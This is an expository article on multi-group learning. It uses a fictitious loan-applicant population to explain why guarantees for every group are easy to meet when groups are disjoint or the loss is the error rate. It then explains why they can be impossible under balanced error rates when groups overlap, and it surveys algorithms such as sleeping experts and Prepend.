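# Why guarantees for every group can be impossible when groups overlap

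## Groups, predictors and what a guarantee for every group asks

Multi-group learning, a branch of statistical learning theory, seeks a single predictor (a rule that gives each case a label) that does about as well on every group as the best available rule for that group. The groups may overlap, since a loan applicant can be both young and self-employed. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, studied this goal for predictions made one after another, and Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formulated it more generally. Both papers also prove that under some measures of performance no predictor can achieve the goal, however much data or computing time is available. This happens only when groups overlap.

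### A population of loan applicants

In this fictitious example, 10,000 people apply to a lender. The lender records two features of each applicant, written x: whether the applicant is under 25 and whether the applicant is self-employed. The label y is 1 if the applicant would repay without missing a payment, and 0 otherwise. Group A is everyone under 25, and group B is everyone self-employed. A group is always a set of cases defined by the features, so membership can be determined from x. The two groups overlap, so they divide the applicants into four disjoint cells: A only, B only, both and neither.

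| Cell | Applicants | Would repay | Label probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only (under 25, employee) | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| A and B (under 25, self-employed) | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| B only (25 or over, self-employed) | 300 | 90 | 0.3 |
| Neither (25 or over, employee) | 9,300 | 8,370 | 0.9 |

The last column is the label probability η(x), the chance that a case with features x has label 1. It is constant within each cell because the lender has so few features; with more, it would vary within a cell too. A group's base rate π is the share of its members with label 1, which is 300/400 = 0.75 for A and 150/400 = 0.375 for B.

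A fixed predictor always gives the same label to applicants with the same features. A randomised predictor draws the label afresh each time, and might approve an applicant in the overlap with probability 0.6. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that picks one rule at random from a list, with probabilities that depend on x, and then applies that rule. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, prefers a fixed predictor so that the same patient always receives the same prediction.

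A predictor may also output a probability as a forecast. A forecast of 0.6 differs from a random decision to approve with probability 0.6, and the difference shows when we measure how well each performs.

### Loss, and the two error rates

A loss, written $L_g(h)$, is a number that says how badly predictor h does on group g; lower is better. It can depend on the members of g and on what h outputs for them, but on nothing outside g. The most familiar loss is the error rate, the share of members who get the wrong label. Rothblum and Yona use the term decomposable for a loss that is the average of a separate penalty for each member:

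$$L_g(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x, y, h(x)) \mid x \in g\big].$$

For the error rate, the penalty ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For forecasts, a common penalty is the squared distance $(h(x)-y)^2$. In the overlap cell, a forecast of 0.6 has an average squared penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the lowest any forecast can reach there. But approving people in the cell at random with probability 0.6 gives the wrong label 48% of the time, which is worse than the 40% error rate from approving everyone.

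The error rate mixes two sorts of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of true 0s labelled 1, and the false negative rate is the share of true 1s labelled 0. Take the predictor that approves all employees and refuses all the self-employed. Group A contains 100 true 0s, of whom this predictor approves 60, so the false positive rate on A is 0.6. It contains 300 true 1s, of whom the predictor refuses 60, so the false negative rate is 0.2. Blum and Lykouris note how the pieces fit together: the error rate is the sum of the two rates, each weighted by how common its label is,

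$$\text{error rate}_g = (1-\pi_g)\,\text{FPR}_g + \pi_g\,\text{FNR}_g,$$

which for A gives 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3.

Neither rate is decomposable by itself. If the lender wrongly approves one applicant in the overlap, A's false positive rate rises by 1/100 and B's by 1/250, because A has 100 true 0s and B has 250. The same mistake raises each group's error rate by 1/400.

### What an average over everyone leaves out

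In this field, a predictor is measured against a benchmark class H, a set of rules fixed in advance. H might contain all straight-line rules, all small decision trees, or a handful of rules that the groups propose. For simplicity, H in the loan example contains just two rules, "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone".

Ordinary learning theory compares a predictor with the best rule in H for the whole population. Here that rule is "approve everyone", which is wrong about 1,240 of the 10,000 applicants, or 12.4%. Among the self-employed it is wrong 62.5% of the time, while "refuse everyone" would be wrong only 37.5% of the time. Because B makes up only 4% of applicants, refusing all the self-employed and approving everyone else would cut B's error rate by 25 percentage points but the overall rate by just one, which a lender looking at the overall figure would hardly notice. In general, a tolerance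 of ε on the whole population allows an excess error within a group of ε divided by the group's share of that population, which can be large for a small group.

Tosh and Hsu (2021) give a medical example in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*. Some aggressive lung cancers are rarer than other types, so a learning algorithm may choose a classifier whose mistakes fall mostly on images of those cancers, since overall accuracy barely drops. They raise the same concern about loan approval, where errors may fall mostly on certain demographic groups even if the lender never records race, because other features act as proxies for it. Rothblum and Yona illustrate the problem with a small group S and a large group T, each with its own excellent linear rule. A learner judged only on the whole population may return T's rule and ignore S.

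### The guarantee

The remedy these researchers propose is to hold the predictor to a separate standard on each group. Write G for the collection of groups. The multi-group guarantee with tolerance ε requires one predictor h such that

$$L_g(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} L_g(h') + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } g \in G \text{ at once.}$$

The rule h′ that attains the minimum can differ between groups, but h must be the same for all of them. In the loan example, the best benchmark rule for A is "approve everyone", with an error rate of 0.25, and the best for B is "refuse everyone", with an error rate of 0.375. Approving everyone puts the error rate on B 0.25 above B's minimum, and refusing everyone puts the error rate on A 0.5 above A's minimum.

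So h often has to come from outside H, which the guarantee allows. Tosh and Hsu illustrate the need with a drawing of two heavily overlapping clouds of points, where the best straight line for one is bad for the other. Any predictor that does well on both must be more complicated than a line.

How much the guarantee protects a group depends on G and H. It gives no protection to a group missing from G, and little to a group in G if H contains only bad rules for that group. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker who wanted to discriminate could deliberately choose G or H to cause either problem.

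Most of the literature is about how many labelled cases a learner needs to meet the guarantee. Small groups supply fewer cases, so Sun and colleagues let the tolerance grow as the group shrinks. A more basic question is whether any predictor can meet the guarantee, even if the whole table of cells is known exactly. For a single group, the best rule in H does, but it is not obvious that a suitable predictor exists when groups overlap.

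### Serving groups well and treating them equally

The guarantee compares the predictor's loss on A with the best benchmark loss on A, and does the same separately for B. It does not compare A with B, whereas many better-known fairness criteria require some quantity, such as the false negative rate, to be equal across groups.

The loan example shows how different the two ideas can be. Suppose the lender approves everyone except the self-employed aged 25 or over. The error rate is then 0.25 on A and 0.325 on B. No rule based on these two features can do better on either group, yet the rates are unequal. Equalising them requires doing worse on A. The lender could do this by refusing 50 of the 300 under-25 employees at random, which would not help any self-employed applicant. Each refusal raises the chance of error from 0.2 to 0.8, so the expected number of errors grows by 30 and A's rate rises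 to 0.325.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that methods for enforcing equality between groups often produce it. Blum and Lykouris had similarly argued that in medicine it would be plainly wrong to give the majority deliberately worse treatment to match a poorly predicted minority. They think that in many settings a group's interest is simply in accurate prediction. A student gains from a place in an honours class only if qualified for it, and a microloan can do serious harm to a borrower who cannot repay. They do see a use for equality criteria where people's interests conflict with accurate prediction, as in criminal justice.

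Conversely, the guarantee can hold in full while one group fares much worse than another because the data about that group are poor. Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, estimates that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation about twice as high for minority consumers as for others. It attributes the gap mainly to the credit records, not the scoring algorithms. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Blattner and Nelson also tried scoring models tuned to minority and low-income borrowers, but the scores were still less accurate for these groups. People with few past loans are hard to assess by any rule. A multi-group guarantee would not change that, but better records might, and Blattner and Nelson estimate that they could remove half the disparity in accuracy.

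### Disjoint groups

If no case belongs to two groups, the guarantee is easy to meet. A combined predictor can check which group g contains each case and apply $h_g$, the best benchmark rule for that group. Since the loss on g depends only on the cases in g, this predictor does exactly as well on every group g as $h_g$ does, so the guarantee holds with ε equal to zero. The loss doesn't need to be decomposable, so the argument also applies to averages of the two error rates.

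Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues studied this construction in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) and showed how much it can help. In their most extreme example, one feature predicts the label perfectly in both a majority and a minority group, but in opposite directions. The most accurate linear rule that ignores membership gets the whole majority right and the whole minority wrong. Even with membership as an extra feature, no single linear rule beats 50% accuracy on both groups. Two linear rules, one for each group, make no mistakes. The groups' objectives are consistent here, but the class of linear rules is too narrow for one rule to meet both. Dwork and colleagues also warn that in some jurisdictions it is illegal to use different rules for different demographic groups in tasks such as hiring.

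*Algorithms for multi-group learning* (Hsu, 2023) points out that nested groups are nearly as easy when the loss is the error rate. If a smaller group is inside a larger one and its own rule makes fewer mistakes there, switching to that rule for the smaller group lowers the error rate of both.

### Overlap and the smallest attainable excess

The look-up recipe fails for the 100 applicants who are both under 25 and self-employed, because A's best benchmark rule approves them and B's refuses them. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, observe that assigning a rule to each group does not define a classifier when the rules disagree in this way. Their example has three cells of equal size. The probability of label 1 is 1/2 for members of only the first group, 2/3 in the overlap and 0 for members of only the second group.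 The best constant label is therefore 1 for the first group and 0 for the second.

Choosing a rule for each cell instead of each group always yields a well-defined predictor, but that predictor may still fail to meet some group's standard. Twenty groups can also create more than a million cells, and Sun and colleagues prove that learning each cell separately performs badly when there are many groups.

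Whether any predictor does so comes down to one number, the smallest attainable excess:

$$\varepsilon^* = \min_{h} \max_{g \in G} \Big[ L_g(h) - \min_{h' \in H} L_g(h') \Big].$$

A predictor's worst excess loss is the largest difference, across all groups, between its loss on a group and the best benchmark loss on that group. The smallest worst excess loss that any predictor can achieve, including randomised ones, is ε*. If ε* is zero or less, some predictor matches or beats the benchmark on every group. If ε* is above zero, the groups conflict, and no predictor can meet the guarantee with a tolerance below ε*.

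Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, train models by minimising an expression of this form, though they search only within the class that also supplies the benchmarks. That restriction would matter a great deal in the loan example, where the best rule inside H has a largest excess of 0.25. They also explain why one should subtract the benchmark loss. A method that minimises the largest raw loss may account only for the group that is hardest to predict. In the loan example that group is B, with a loss of 0.325, and the random refusals of young employees leave the largest raw loss unchanged but add 0.075 to A's excess. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) also subtracts the benchmark loss to remove each group's intrinsic difficulty, so that the remaining figures are comparable.

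With the error rate as the loss, the candidates for the loan example compare as follows.

| Predictor | Excess on A | Excess on B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Refuse everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Approve A only, refuse B only, refuse the overlap | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Approve A only, refuse B only, toss a fair coin in the overlap | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.025 |
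| Approve A only, refuse B only, approve the overlap | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

No rule has an error rate below 0.25 on A, so the last predictor cannot be beaten and ε* is exactly zero. The two groups' best benchmark rules disagree about 100 people, but there is still no conflict, and B even does better than under its own best benchmark rule. Groups can conflict under other losses. For the plain average of the false positive and false negative rates, Blum and Lykouris constructed two overlapping groups for which ε* is well above zero.

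## When disagreement on the overlap is a contradiction and when it is not

In the loan example, the two groups' best benchmark rules disagree about 100 people, yet one predictor serves both groups. Rothblum and Yona give an example, which they call contrived, where no predictor can do this. Two groups, S and T, share some members. The loss on S is 0 if every member of S gets the label 0, and 1 otherwise. The loss on T is 0 if every member of T gets the label 1, and 1 otherwise. If the benchmark class contains the rules "label everyone 0" and "label everyone 1", the best benchmark loss is 0 for both groups. A predictor that matched it on both would have to label the shared members both 0 and 1, which is impossible.

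Every fixed predictor therefore has a loss of 1 on at least one of the groups. If a single coin toss instead decides the label of the whole overlap, each group has an expected loss of 1/2. No predictor can bring both expected losses below 1/2, because the two losses always add up to at least 1. So ε* is 1/2. More data would not reduce it, because the losses in this example do not depend on the true labels.

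### What a contradiction needs

The example leads to a contradiction only because it meets three conditions. First, the overlap must contain someone; otherwise a predictor could label all of S 0 and all of T 1. Second, each group must have a strict preference about the overlap, meaning that its loss is lower under some labels there than under others. If T's loss were 0 whatever labels the shared members got, the predictor could label them 0 and satisfy S. Third, the groups must prefer opposite labels for the same cases. If S's loss depended on one half of the overlap and T's loss on the other half, a predictor could label the first half 0 and the second half 1.

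More generally, a predictor can meet the standards for two groups A and B exactly when some labelling of the overlap allows both groups to reach their benchmark losses, assuming the best possible labels for the rest of each group. The overlap decides this because labels outside it affect at most one of the groups. In the bare example, S needs all 0s on the overlap and T needs all 1s, so no predictor meets both standards.

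The test compares labels on the overlap, but each benchmark rule is chosen for its performance on a whole group. A rule can be the best in H for a group because it does well on members outside the overlap, even if it does badly on the overlap. So two groups' best rules can disagree on the overlap even when the same label there would be better for both groups.

### A disagreement that costs neither group anything

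This happens in the three-cell example of Ardeshir and colleagues. The cells are equal in size, and the probability that the label is 1 is 1/2 in the first group only, 2/3 in the overlap and 0 in the second group only. One benchmark rule labels everyone 0 and the other labels everyone 1. Labelling everyone 1 is wrong for half of the first cell and a third of the overlap, so its error rate on the first group is the average of 1/2 and 1/3, which is 5/12. The other entries are calculated the same way.

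| Predictor | Error on first group | Error on second group |
|---|---|---|
| Label everyone 1 | 5/12 | 2/3 |
| Label everyone 0 | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Label 0 those in the second group only, and everyone else 1 | 5/12 | 1/6 |

The groups' best constants disagree about the overlap, but the second group can reach its standard of 1/3 with either label there. Its best constant is 0 only because all its members outside the overlap have label 0. For the shared members, 0 is wrong two times out of three. The predictor in the last row labels them 1, which keeps the first group at its standard and halves the second group's error.

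Ardeshir and colleagues use the example to warn against considering only predictors that copy some benchmark rule on the whole of each group. Because the groups overlap, a predictor that copies a constant rule on each group must copy the same one on both, so only the two constant rules remain. The better of them leaves the first group 1/6 above its standard, and choosing between them at random still leaves one group at least 1/9 above. A designer who considered only these predictors would conclude that the groups conflict, although the conflict comes entirely from the restriction.

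### Why counted errors cannot conflict

The groups in the example don't conflict because the loss is the error rate. With this loss, the better label for a case is the same in every group that contains it, so there is no conflict however many groups there are.

To prove this, write e(x, a) for the probability that label a is wrong for a case with features x. Label 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and label 0 with probability η(x). Membership depends only on the features, so knowing that a case belongs to g adds nothing to what x already reveals about its label. The error rate of a predictor h on g is then

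$$L_g(h) = \sum_{x \in g} \frac{P(x)}{P(g)}\, e(x, h(x)),$$

where P(x) is the share of the population with features x and P(g) is the share in the group. The group affects this sum in two ways: it determines which x appear, and it divides everything by P(g). Neither changes which label has the smaller e(x, a). Now let h\* be the predictor that gives label 1 when η(x) is at least 1/2 and label 0 otherwise. It makes every term as small as possible, so $L_g(h^*) \le L_g(h)$ for every predictor h and every group g. No benchmark rule beats h\* on any group, and ε\* is therefore zero or less.

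The same proof works for any decomposable loss if we replace e(x, a) with the expected penalty. For example, the best output under the squared penalty is the forecast η(x). A general theorem of Rothblum and Yona shows that some non-decomposable losses are also safe.

The proof assumes that a mistake about a person counts equally in every group that contains that person. Blum and Lykouris describe such individuals as "equally important to the different groups they belong to". Suppose that in the loan example a default harms the self-employed so much that a wrong approval counts as three mistakes in B but still as one in A. In the overlap, where 60% would repay, the expected penalty in B is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for approval and 0.6 for refusal. In A, it is 0.4 for approval and 0.6 for refusal. For the same 100 people, the better decision is therefore refusal under B's penalties and approval under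 A's.

B's best benchmark rule is still "refuse everyone", with a loss of 0.375. Approving the overlap would raise B's loss to 0.525, and refusing it would raise A's loss from 0.25 to 0.30. The best compromise approves each shared applicant with probability 1/4, which leaves each group's loss 0.0375 above its standard. The unequal penalties that cause this need not be deliberate. Averaging the false positive and false negative rates creates them, because the weight of a mistake then depends on the group's base rate.

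A solution exists, since the predictor h\* is one, but a lender could rarely compute it. With a hundred recorded features, almost every applicant is unique, and one label per applicant is not enough to tell whether η(x) is above 1/2. Meeting the multi-group guarantee requires less than computing h\*, and researchers have found ways to do it without estimating η(x).

### Sleeping experts

Blum and Lykouris consider applicants who arrive one at a time. Their method treats each rule a group proposes as an "expert", which is awake when the current applicant belongs to that group and asleep otherwise. If two groups propose the same rule, the method makes two copies, because the rule may suit one group and not the other. The decision-maker can also add experts that are always awake, to protect performance on the whole population.

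1. The applicant's features determine which experts are awake, and each of those gives its label.
2. The learner picks an awake expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the experts' current weights, and uses its label.
3. The true label becomes known. The learner raises the weight of each awake expert whose loss was lower than the learner's own expected loss, and lowers the weight of each one whose loss was higher. Sleeping experts keep their weights.

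For an applicant in the overlap, experts from both groups are awake and may disagree. A simple version of the weight update, less refined than those in the published algorithms, shows why neither group ends up much worse off than under its own best rule. Start all N experts at weight 1. In each round let $\ell_i$ be the loss of expert i and $\hat\ell$ the learner's expected loss, which is the weighted average of the awake experts' losses. Multiply the weight $w_i$ of each awake expert by $1 + \lambda(\hat\ell - \ell_i)$, where λ is a small positive number called the learning rate. The total weight then changes by

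$$\lambda \sum_{i \text{ awake}} w_i(\hat\ell - \ell_i) = 0,$$

so it stays at N forever, and no single weight can exceed N. But an expert that kept beating the learner would see its weight grow exponentially. Let R be the learner's total loss on the members of g minus the expert's total loss on them, and let T(g) be the number of members who have arrived. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z² for z between −1/2 and 1/2, gives

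$$\ln N \ge \lambda R - \lambda^2\, T(g), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \le \frac{\ln N}{\lambda} + \lambda\, T(g).$$

With $\lambda = \sqrt{\ln N / T(g)}$, the bound becomes $R \le 2\sqrt{T(g)\ln N}$. For 100 experts and a group of 10,000 members, the learner's average loss on the group is at most 4.3 percentage points above that of the group's best expert, and this limit shrinks as more members arrive. Blum and Lykouris obtain a bound of the same form for every group at once with an existing algorithm, AdaNormalHedge.

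The changes in weight cancel in the first equation because every awake expert is compared with the same number, the learner's expected loss in that round. If a mistake about a shared applicant produced a different loss for A than for B, the changes would no longer add up to zero. The case-by-case proof also requires the loss to be the same for both groups.

Blum and Lykouris also interpret the guarantee economically, as meaning that a group of borrowers would gain almost nothing by leaving to set up its own lender with its own rules. But they prove that under the usual sleeping-experts algorithms, a group can sometimes do better by withholding one of its rules.

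Lenders face a further difficulty, because they learn whether an applicant would have repaid only if they approve the loan. To handle this, Blum and Lykouris let the learner pay for the label of an occasional applicant, chosen at random, at the price of one full mistake. They offer three versions, and each has a weakness:

- A separate learner for each cell has an excess total loss on g of order $T(g)^{2/3}$, but multiplied by a factor of $2^{|G|/3}$, where |G| is the number of groups. With 20 groups the factor is about 100.
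- Sleeping experts with purchases at a fixed frequency avoid that factor. Their excess also grows with the number of people in the whole population, so the guarantee is weak for small groups.
- Adjusting the frequency to the groups' sizes removes both problems, but the excess rises to order $T(g)^{3/4}$, multiplied by the number of groups.

In most applications the data are a fixed sample. Tosh and Hsu adapt the method by feeding the sample to the learner one case at a time and saving its weights at every step. To label a new case, the final predictor picks one of the saved sets of weights at random and then draws an awake expert from it. For a finite benchmark class, the number of labelled cases this requires is of order

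$$\frac{\log(|G||H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma},$$

where γ is the share of the population in the smallest group and δ is the probability that the procedure fails. By Tosh and Hsu's reckoning, the more general algorithm of Rothblum and Yona needs a number that grows like 1/ε⁸.

However, with a sample of 50,000 cases, the result is a random mixture of 50,000 predictors, each itself random. In *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, Deng and Hsu (2024) doubt that anyone could implement the method in practice, since it also has to go through every rule in the benchmark class one by one.

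### Prepend

Tosh and Hsu also propose a much simpler algorithm, Prepend, which Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth found independently. It produces a decision list, a chain of instructions like "if the case is in this group, use this rule; otherwise go on". The list starts with the single rule in H that does best on the whole sample. Prepend then looks for a group g and a rule h in H such that h beats the current list on g by at least the tolerance ε. If it finds one, it puts "if the case is in g, use h" at the front of the list and searches again. It stops when no such pair remains, which is exactly when the list meets the guarantee on the sample.

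Here is Prepend on the loan example with a tolerance of 0.04.

| Decision list | Error on A | Error on B | Wrong labels overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1,240 |
| If self-employed, refuse; otherwise approve | 0.30 | 0.375 | 1,140 |
| If under 25, approve; otherwise, if self-employed, refuse; otherwise approve | 0.25 | 0.325 | 1,120 |

The first correction lowers B's error to B's standard but refuses the 100 shared applicants, which puts A's error 0.05 above A's standard. The second correction approves them again. Most of them would repay, so B's error falls too, and the process stops.

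In general, a correction for one group can make another group worse, and Prepend may have to return to a group that it has already corrected. This might seem to allow it to go back and forth between two groups forever. The reason it cannot is that each correction changes labels only inside g. The error rate on the whole population therefore falls by

$$P(g)\,\big[L_g(\text{old list}) - L_g(h)\big] \ge \gamma\varepsilon.$$

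If the first rule has an overall error rate of α, there can be at most α/(γε) corrections, because the overall rate cannot drop below zero. In the loan example α is 0.124 and γ is 0.04, so the limit is 77 corrections, though two are enough.

Without a common total, Prepend might never stop. In the bare example, it would add "if in T, label 1" to bring T's loss to 0, which raises S's loss to 1. It would then add "if in S, label 0", which does the reverse, and keep alternating between the two rules. No quantity falls at each step, because each new rule lowers one group's loss by raising the other's.

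Tosh and Hsu prove that a designer cannot, in general, skip the repeated search and fix the order of the list in advance using only each group's size and each rule's error rate on it. They construct two populations that match on all these figures, yet every decision list misses some group's standard by at least 1/8 in at least one of them.

Two populations can have the same group error rates but need different labels on the overlap. Take three cells of equal size again. In one population, everyone in the overlap has label 1 and everyone else has label 0. In the other, the labels are reversed. Both constant rules are wrong for half of each group in both populations, but the best label for the overlap is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Choosing that label therefore requires data about the shared members themselves. A majority vote among the groups' rules can also fail. Tosh and Hsu give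 a case with three groups and two rules in which the vote leaves some group's error more than 1/4 above its standard, whichever rule each group contributes.

Prepend's simplicity has a price in data. A decision list with up to 1/(γε) entries can take very many forms, and the sample must be large enough to judge all of them reliably. The requirement is of order

$$\frac{\log(|G||H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3\gamma^2},$$

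which exceeds the sleeping-experts figure by a factor of 1/(γε). For a tolerance of 0.05 and a smallest group of 4%, that factor is 500, leaving constants aside. These are worst-case bounds, so the difference in practice may be much smaller.

Deng and Hsu show that the trade-off disappears when any two groups are either disjoint or nested. Their algorithm, MGL-Tree, starts with the whole population and refines its predictions on smaller and smaller groups. It produces a single decision tree whose error bounds match those of sleeping experts. On twelve US census datasets, with tasks such as predicting income and health insurance coverage, MGL-Tree was consistently at least as accurate as Prepend. But such a collection of groups could not include both the young and the self-employed, because those two groups overlap only partly.

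### When every group has a perfect rule

In problems with less noise than lending, H may contain a rule for each group that makes no mistakes on that group, though different groups may need different rules. Researchers call this the group-realizable setting, and a learner needs far fewer cases in it. The perfect rules for two overlapping groups must agree on the overlap, since both give everyone there the true label.

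Ardeshir and colleagues prove that a sample of order

$$\frac{(d_H + d_G)\log(1/\gamma\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma\varepsilon}$$

is enough. Here $d_H$ and $d_G$ are the VC dimensions of the benchmark rules and of the collection of groups. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is: it is the largest number of cases that the class can split into 0s and 1s in every possible way. The important change is that ε appears in the denominator where the general bound has ε². For a tolerance of 0.01 this reduces the requirement roughly a hundredfold, apart from logarithms and constants. Tosh and Hsu had a similar bound for finitely many groups, and the newer result also covers infinite collections with a finite VC dimension.

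The method considers every predictor that, on each group, agrees with some rule in H, and chooses any one that fits all the labels in the sample. This set can be enormous. For example, if every case is its own group and H contains the two constants, the set includes every possible labelling. A learner that searched such a large set would ordinarily learn nothing about cases outside the sample. It succeeds here because the guarantee measures errors one group at a time, and within a group each of these predictors matches a single rule from H.

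Ardeshir and colleagues prove that finding such a predictor is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from making the rules agree on the overlaps. Their proof starts from a known hard problem about clauses with three entries, where each entry is a variable or its negation. The task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause has exactly one true entry. They turn each clause into a group whose members include its three variables, and label 1 stands for "true". The usable rules for that group are the ones that make exactly one of the clause's entries true. Clauses that share a variable become overlapping groups.

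In the clauses (a, b, c) and (not a, b, d), choosing b as the true entry in the first clause makes a false. Then "not a" and b are both true in the second clause, which breaks the requirement that each clause have exactly one true entry. So a rule that works for the first group leaves no usable rule for the second. Here it is easy to switch to a or c, but with thousands of linked clauses there may be no practical way to find a consistent set of choices. The problem remains hard even when there are few groups and it is easy to find a rule in H that fits any given data.

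The multi-group guarantee, however, requires only a low error rate on each group, and a predictor can achieve that without copying any one rule throughout a group. Ardeshir and colleagues therefore suggest using half of the sample to find a rule for each group separately, ignoring any disagreements, and the other half to combine these rules with sleeping experts. This runs in reasonable time as long as there are not too many groups and a fitting rule for one group is easy to find. The combined predictor may match none of the benchmark rules on the overlaps, but it still has a low error rate on every group.

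Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*, improve the error bounds in this setting with a different technique. To label a new case, their method adds it to the n sample cases and lists every labelling of all n + 1 cases that is possible if each group has a perfect rule in H. It then draws a graph with a point for each labelling and a line between any two that differ on exactly one case. The known labels leave either one possible labelling, which gives the prediction, or two joined by a line. If there are two, the method uses the one it chose for that line beforehand.

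If the true labelling loses k of its lines, then k of the n + 1 cases would each be mislabelled if it were the new one. The method must therefore choose so that no labelling loses many lines. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth solved this problem for a single population in 1994. With several groups, each labelling has a separate limit for each group, and a line whose ends differ on a shared case counts against the limits of every group containing that case. Bergam and colleagues express these limits as a linear programme and argue that it always has a solution.

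The newer paper measures error on a group as the share of the whole population that is both in the group and mislabelled. Its bound on the expected error falls like 1/n for a single group chosen before anyone sees the sample, and like log n / n for all groups at once. Ardeshir and colleagues' bound also falls like log n / n, but the newer bound removes the logarithm from the part that depends on the benchmark rules.

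The remaining logarithm is unavoidable when there are many groups. If 100 groups each make up 1% of the population, and the labels in one group reveal nothing about the labels in another, a learner has to guess the labels of any group missing from its sample. After 100 random cases, each group has a 37% chance of being missing, so about 37 groups will be. Seeing every group at least once takes about 519 cases on average, and for k equally sized groups the number grows like k log k. These groups are disjoint, so overlap does not cause the slower rate.

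## Averages of false positive and false negative rates

Sleeping experts and Prepend work because a mistake about a person counts equally in every group that contains that person. This is not true of a very common loss, the plain average of a group's false positive and false negative rates. Researchers call this average the balanced error rate, and balanced accuracy is one minus that rate.

*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the usual reason for preferring balanced accuracy to the error rate. If only 5% of cases have label 1, a classifier that labels everything 0 is 95% accurate but never finds a 1. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as a coin toss. Such imbalance is common in fraud detection and medical diagnosis, and *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) lists balanced accuracy, which it calls the "AM measure", among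 the measures researchers often use there.

The loss causes no special difficulty for a single group, but it does when groups overlap. Blum and Lykouris note that a learner can minimise it for one group, even when cases arrive one at a time, by weighting each case according to how many others share its label.

### Two groups with opposite needs

The impossibility theorem of Blum and Lykouris concerns two groups, A and B, that are unrelated to the groups in the loan example. Each group shares 20% of its members with the other. With 1,000 members in each group, the population looks like this:

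| Cell | People | Label 1 | Label 0 | Label probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 800 | 800 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| B only | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

In the overlap the label is a fair coin toss given the features, so no predictor can tell the 1s from the 0s there.

A's rule labels members of A alone as 1 and members of the overlap as 0. It makes no false positives and misses 100 of A's 900 true 1s, so its false negative rate is 1/9 and the average of the two rates is 1/18. B's rule labels members of B alone as 0 and members of the overlap as 1. It makes no false negatives and wrongly labels 100 of B's 900 true 0s as 1, so its false positive rate is 1/9 and the average is again 1/18.

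A single predictor should obviously label A only 1 and B only 0. The one open choice is the share p of the overlap that gets label 1. It makes no difference which shared members these are, or whether a rule or a random draw picks them, because nothing in the features separates the 1s from the 0s. All of A's true 0s are in the overlap, so A's false positive rate is p. Its false negative rate is (1 − p)/9. For B, the false positive rate is p/9 and the false negative rate is 1 − p. The averages are therefore

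$$L_A = \frac12\Big(p + \frac{1-p}{9}\Big) = \frac{1+8p}{18}, \qquad L_B = \frac12\Big(\frac{p}{9} + 1 - p\Big) = \frac{9-8p}{18}.$$

| Share of the overlap labelled 1 | A's loss | B's loss | Larger excess over 1/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/18 | 9/18 | 8/18 |
| 1/4 | 3/18 | 7/18 | 6/18 |
| 1/2 | 5/18 | 5/18 | 4/18 |
| 3/4 | 7/18 | 3/18 | 6/18 |
| 1 | 9/18 | 1/18 | 8/18 |

The two groups' losses always add up to 10/18, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. The fairest split gives each group a loss of 5/18, which is 4/18 above the standard, so ε\* = 2/9. A fixed predictor with no feature to divide the overlap by can only choose p = 0 or p = 1, and either choice leaves one group 4/9 above its standard.

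Blum and Lykouris's published proof is shorter and gives a slightly weaker figure, 1/4 instead of 5/18. If p is above 1/2, A's false positive rate is above 1/2. Otherwise, B's false negative rate is at least 1/2. Either way, at least one group's average of the two rates is at least 1/4. They leave out the smaller of the two rates, which adds 1/36 to each group's average at the fairest split and accounts for the difference between 1/4 and 5/18. The weaker figure is enough for their purpose, since 1/4 is four and a half times 1/18.

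The error rate would not show any of this, because every choice of p mislabels 100 of the 200 shared members on average and so gives both groups an error rate of 10%.

One might expect the conflict to fade as the overlap shrinks, but in this construction it gets worse. If the groups share a fraction s of their members, the same calculation gives

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1-s}{2(2-s)}.$$

Cutting the overlap from 20% to 2% raises ε\* from 0.222 to 0.247. However small the overlap is, it still contains every true 0 in A and every true 1 in B, so the labels assigned to its members determine A's entire false positive rate and B's entire false negative rate. ε\* approaches 1/4 as the overlap shrinks toward zero, and the conflict disappears only when the overlap is empty.

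### Why the same mistake has two different weights

If the predictor gives label 1 to a shared person whose true label is 0, A's false positive rate rises by 1/100, because A has 100 true 0s, while B's rises by only 1/900, because B has 900. Giving label 0 to a shared person whose true label is 1 adds 1/900 to A's false negative rate and 1/100 to B's. A false positive in the overlap therefore raises A's average nine times as much as a false negative does, and the reverse is true for B. Since both mistakes are equally likely there, A's average is lower when shared people get label 0, and B's is lower when they get label 1.

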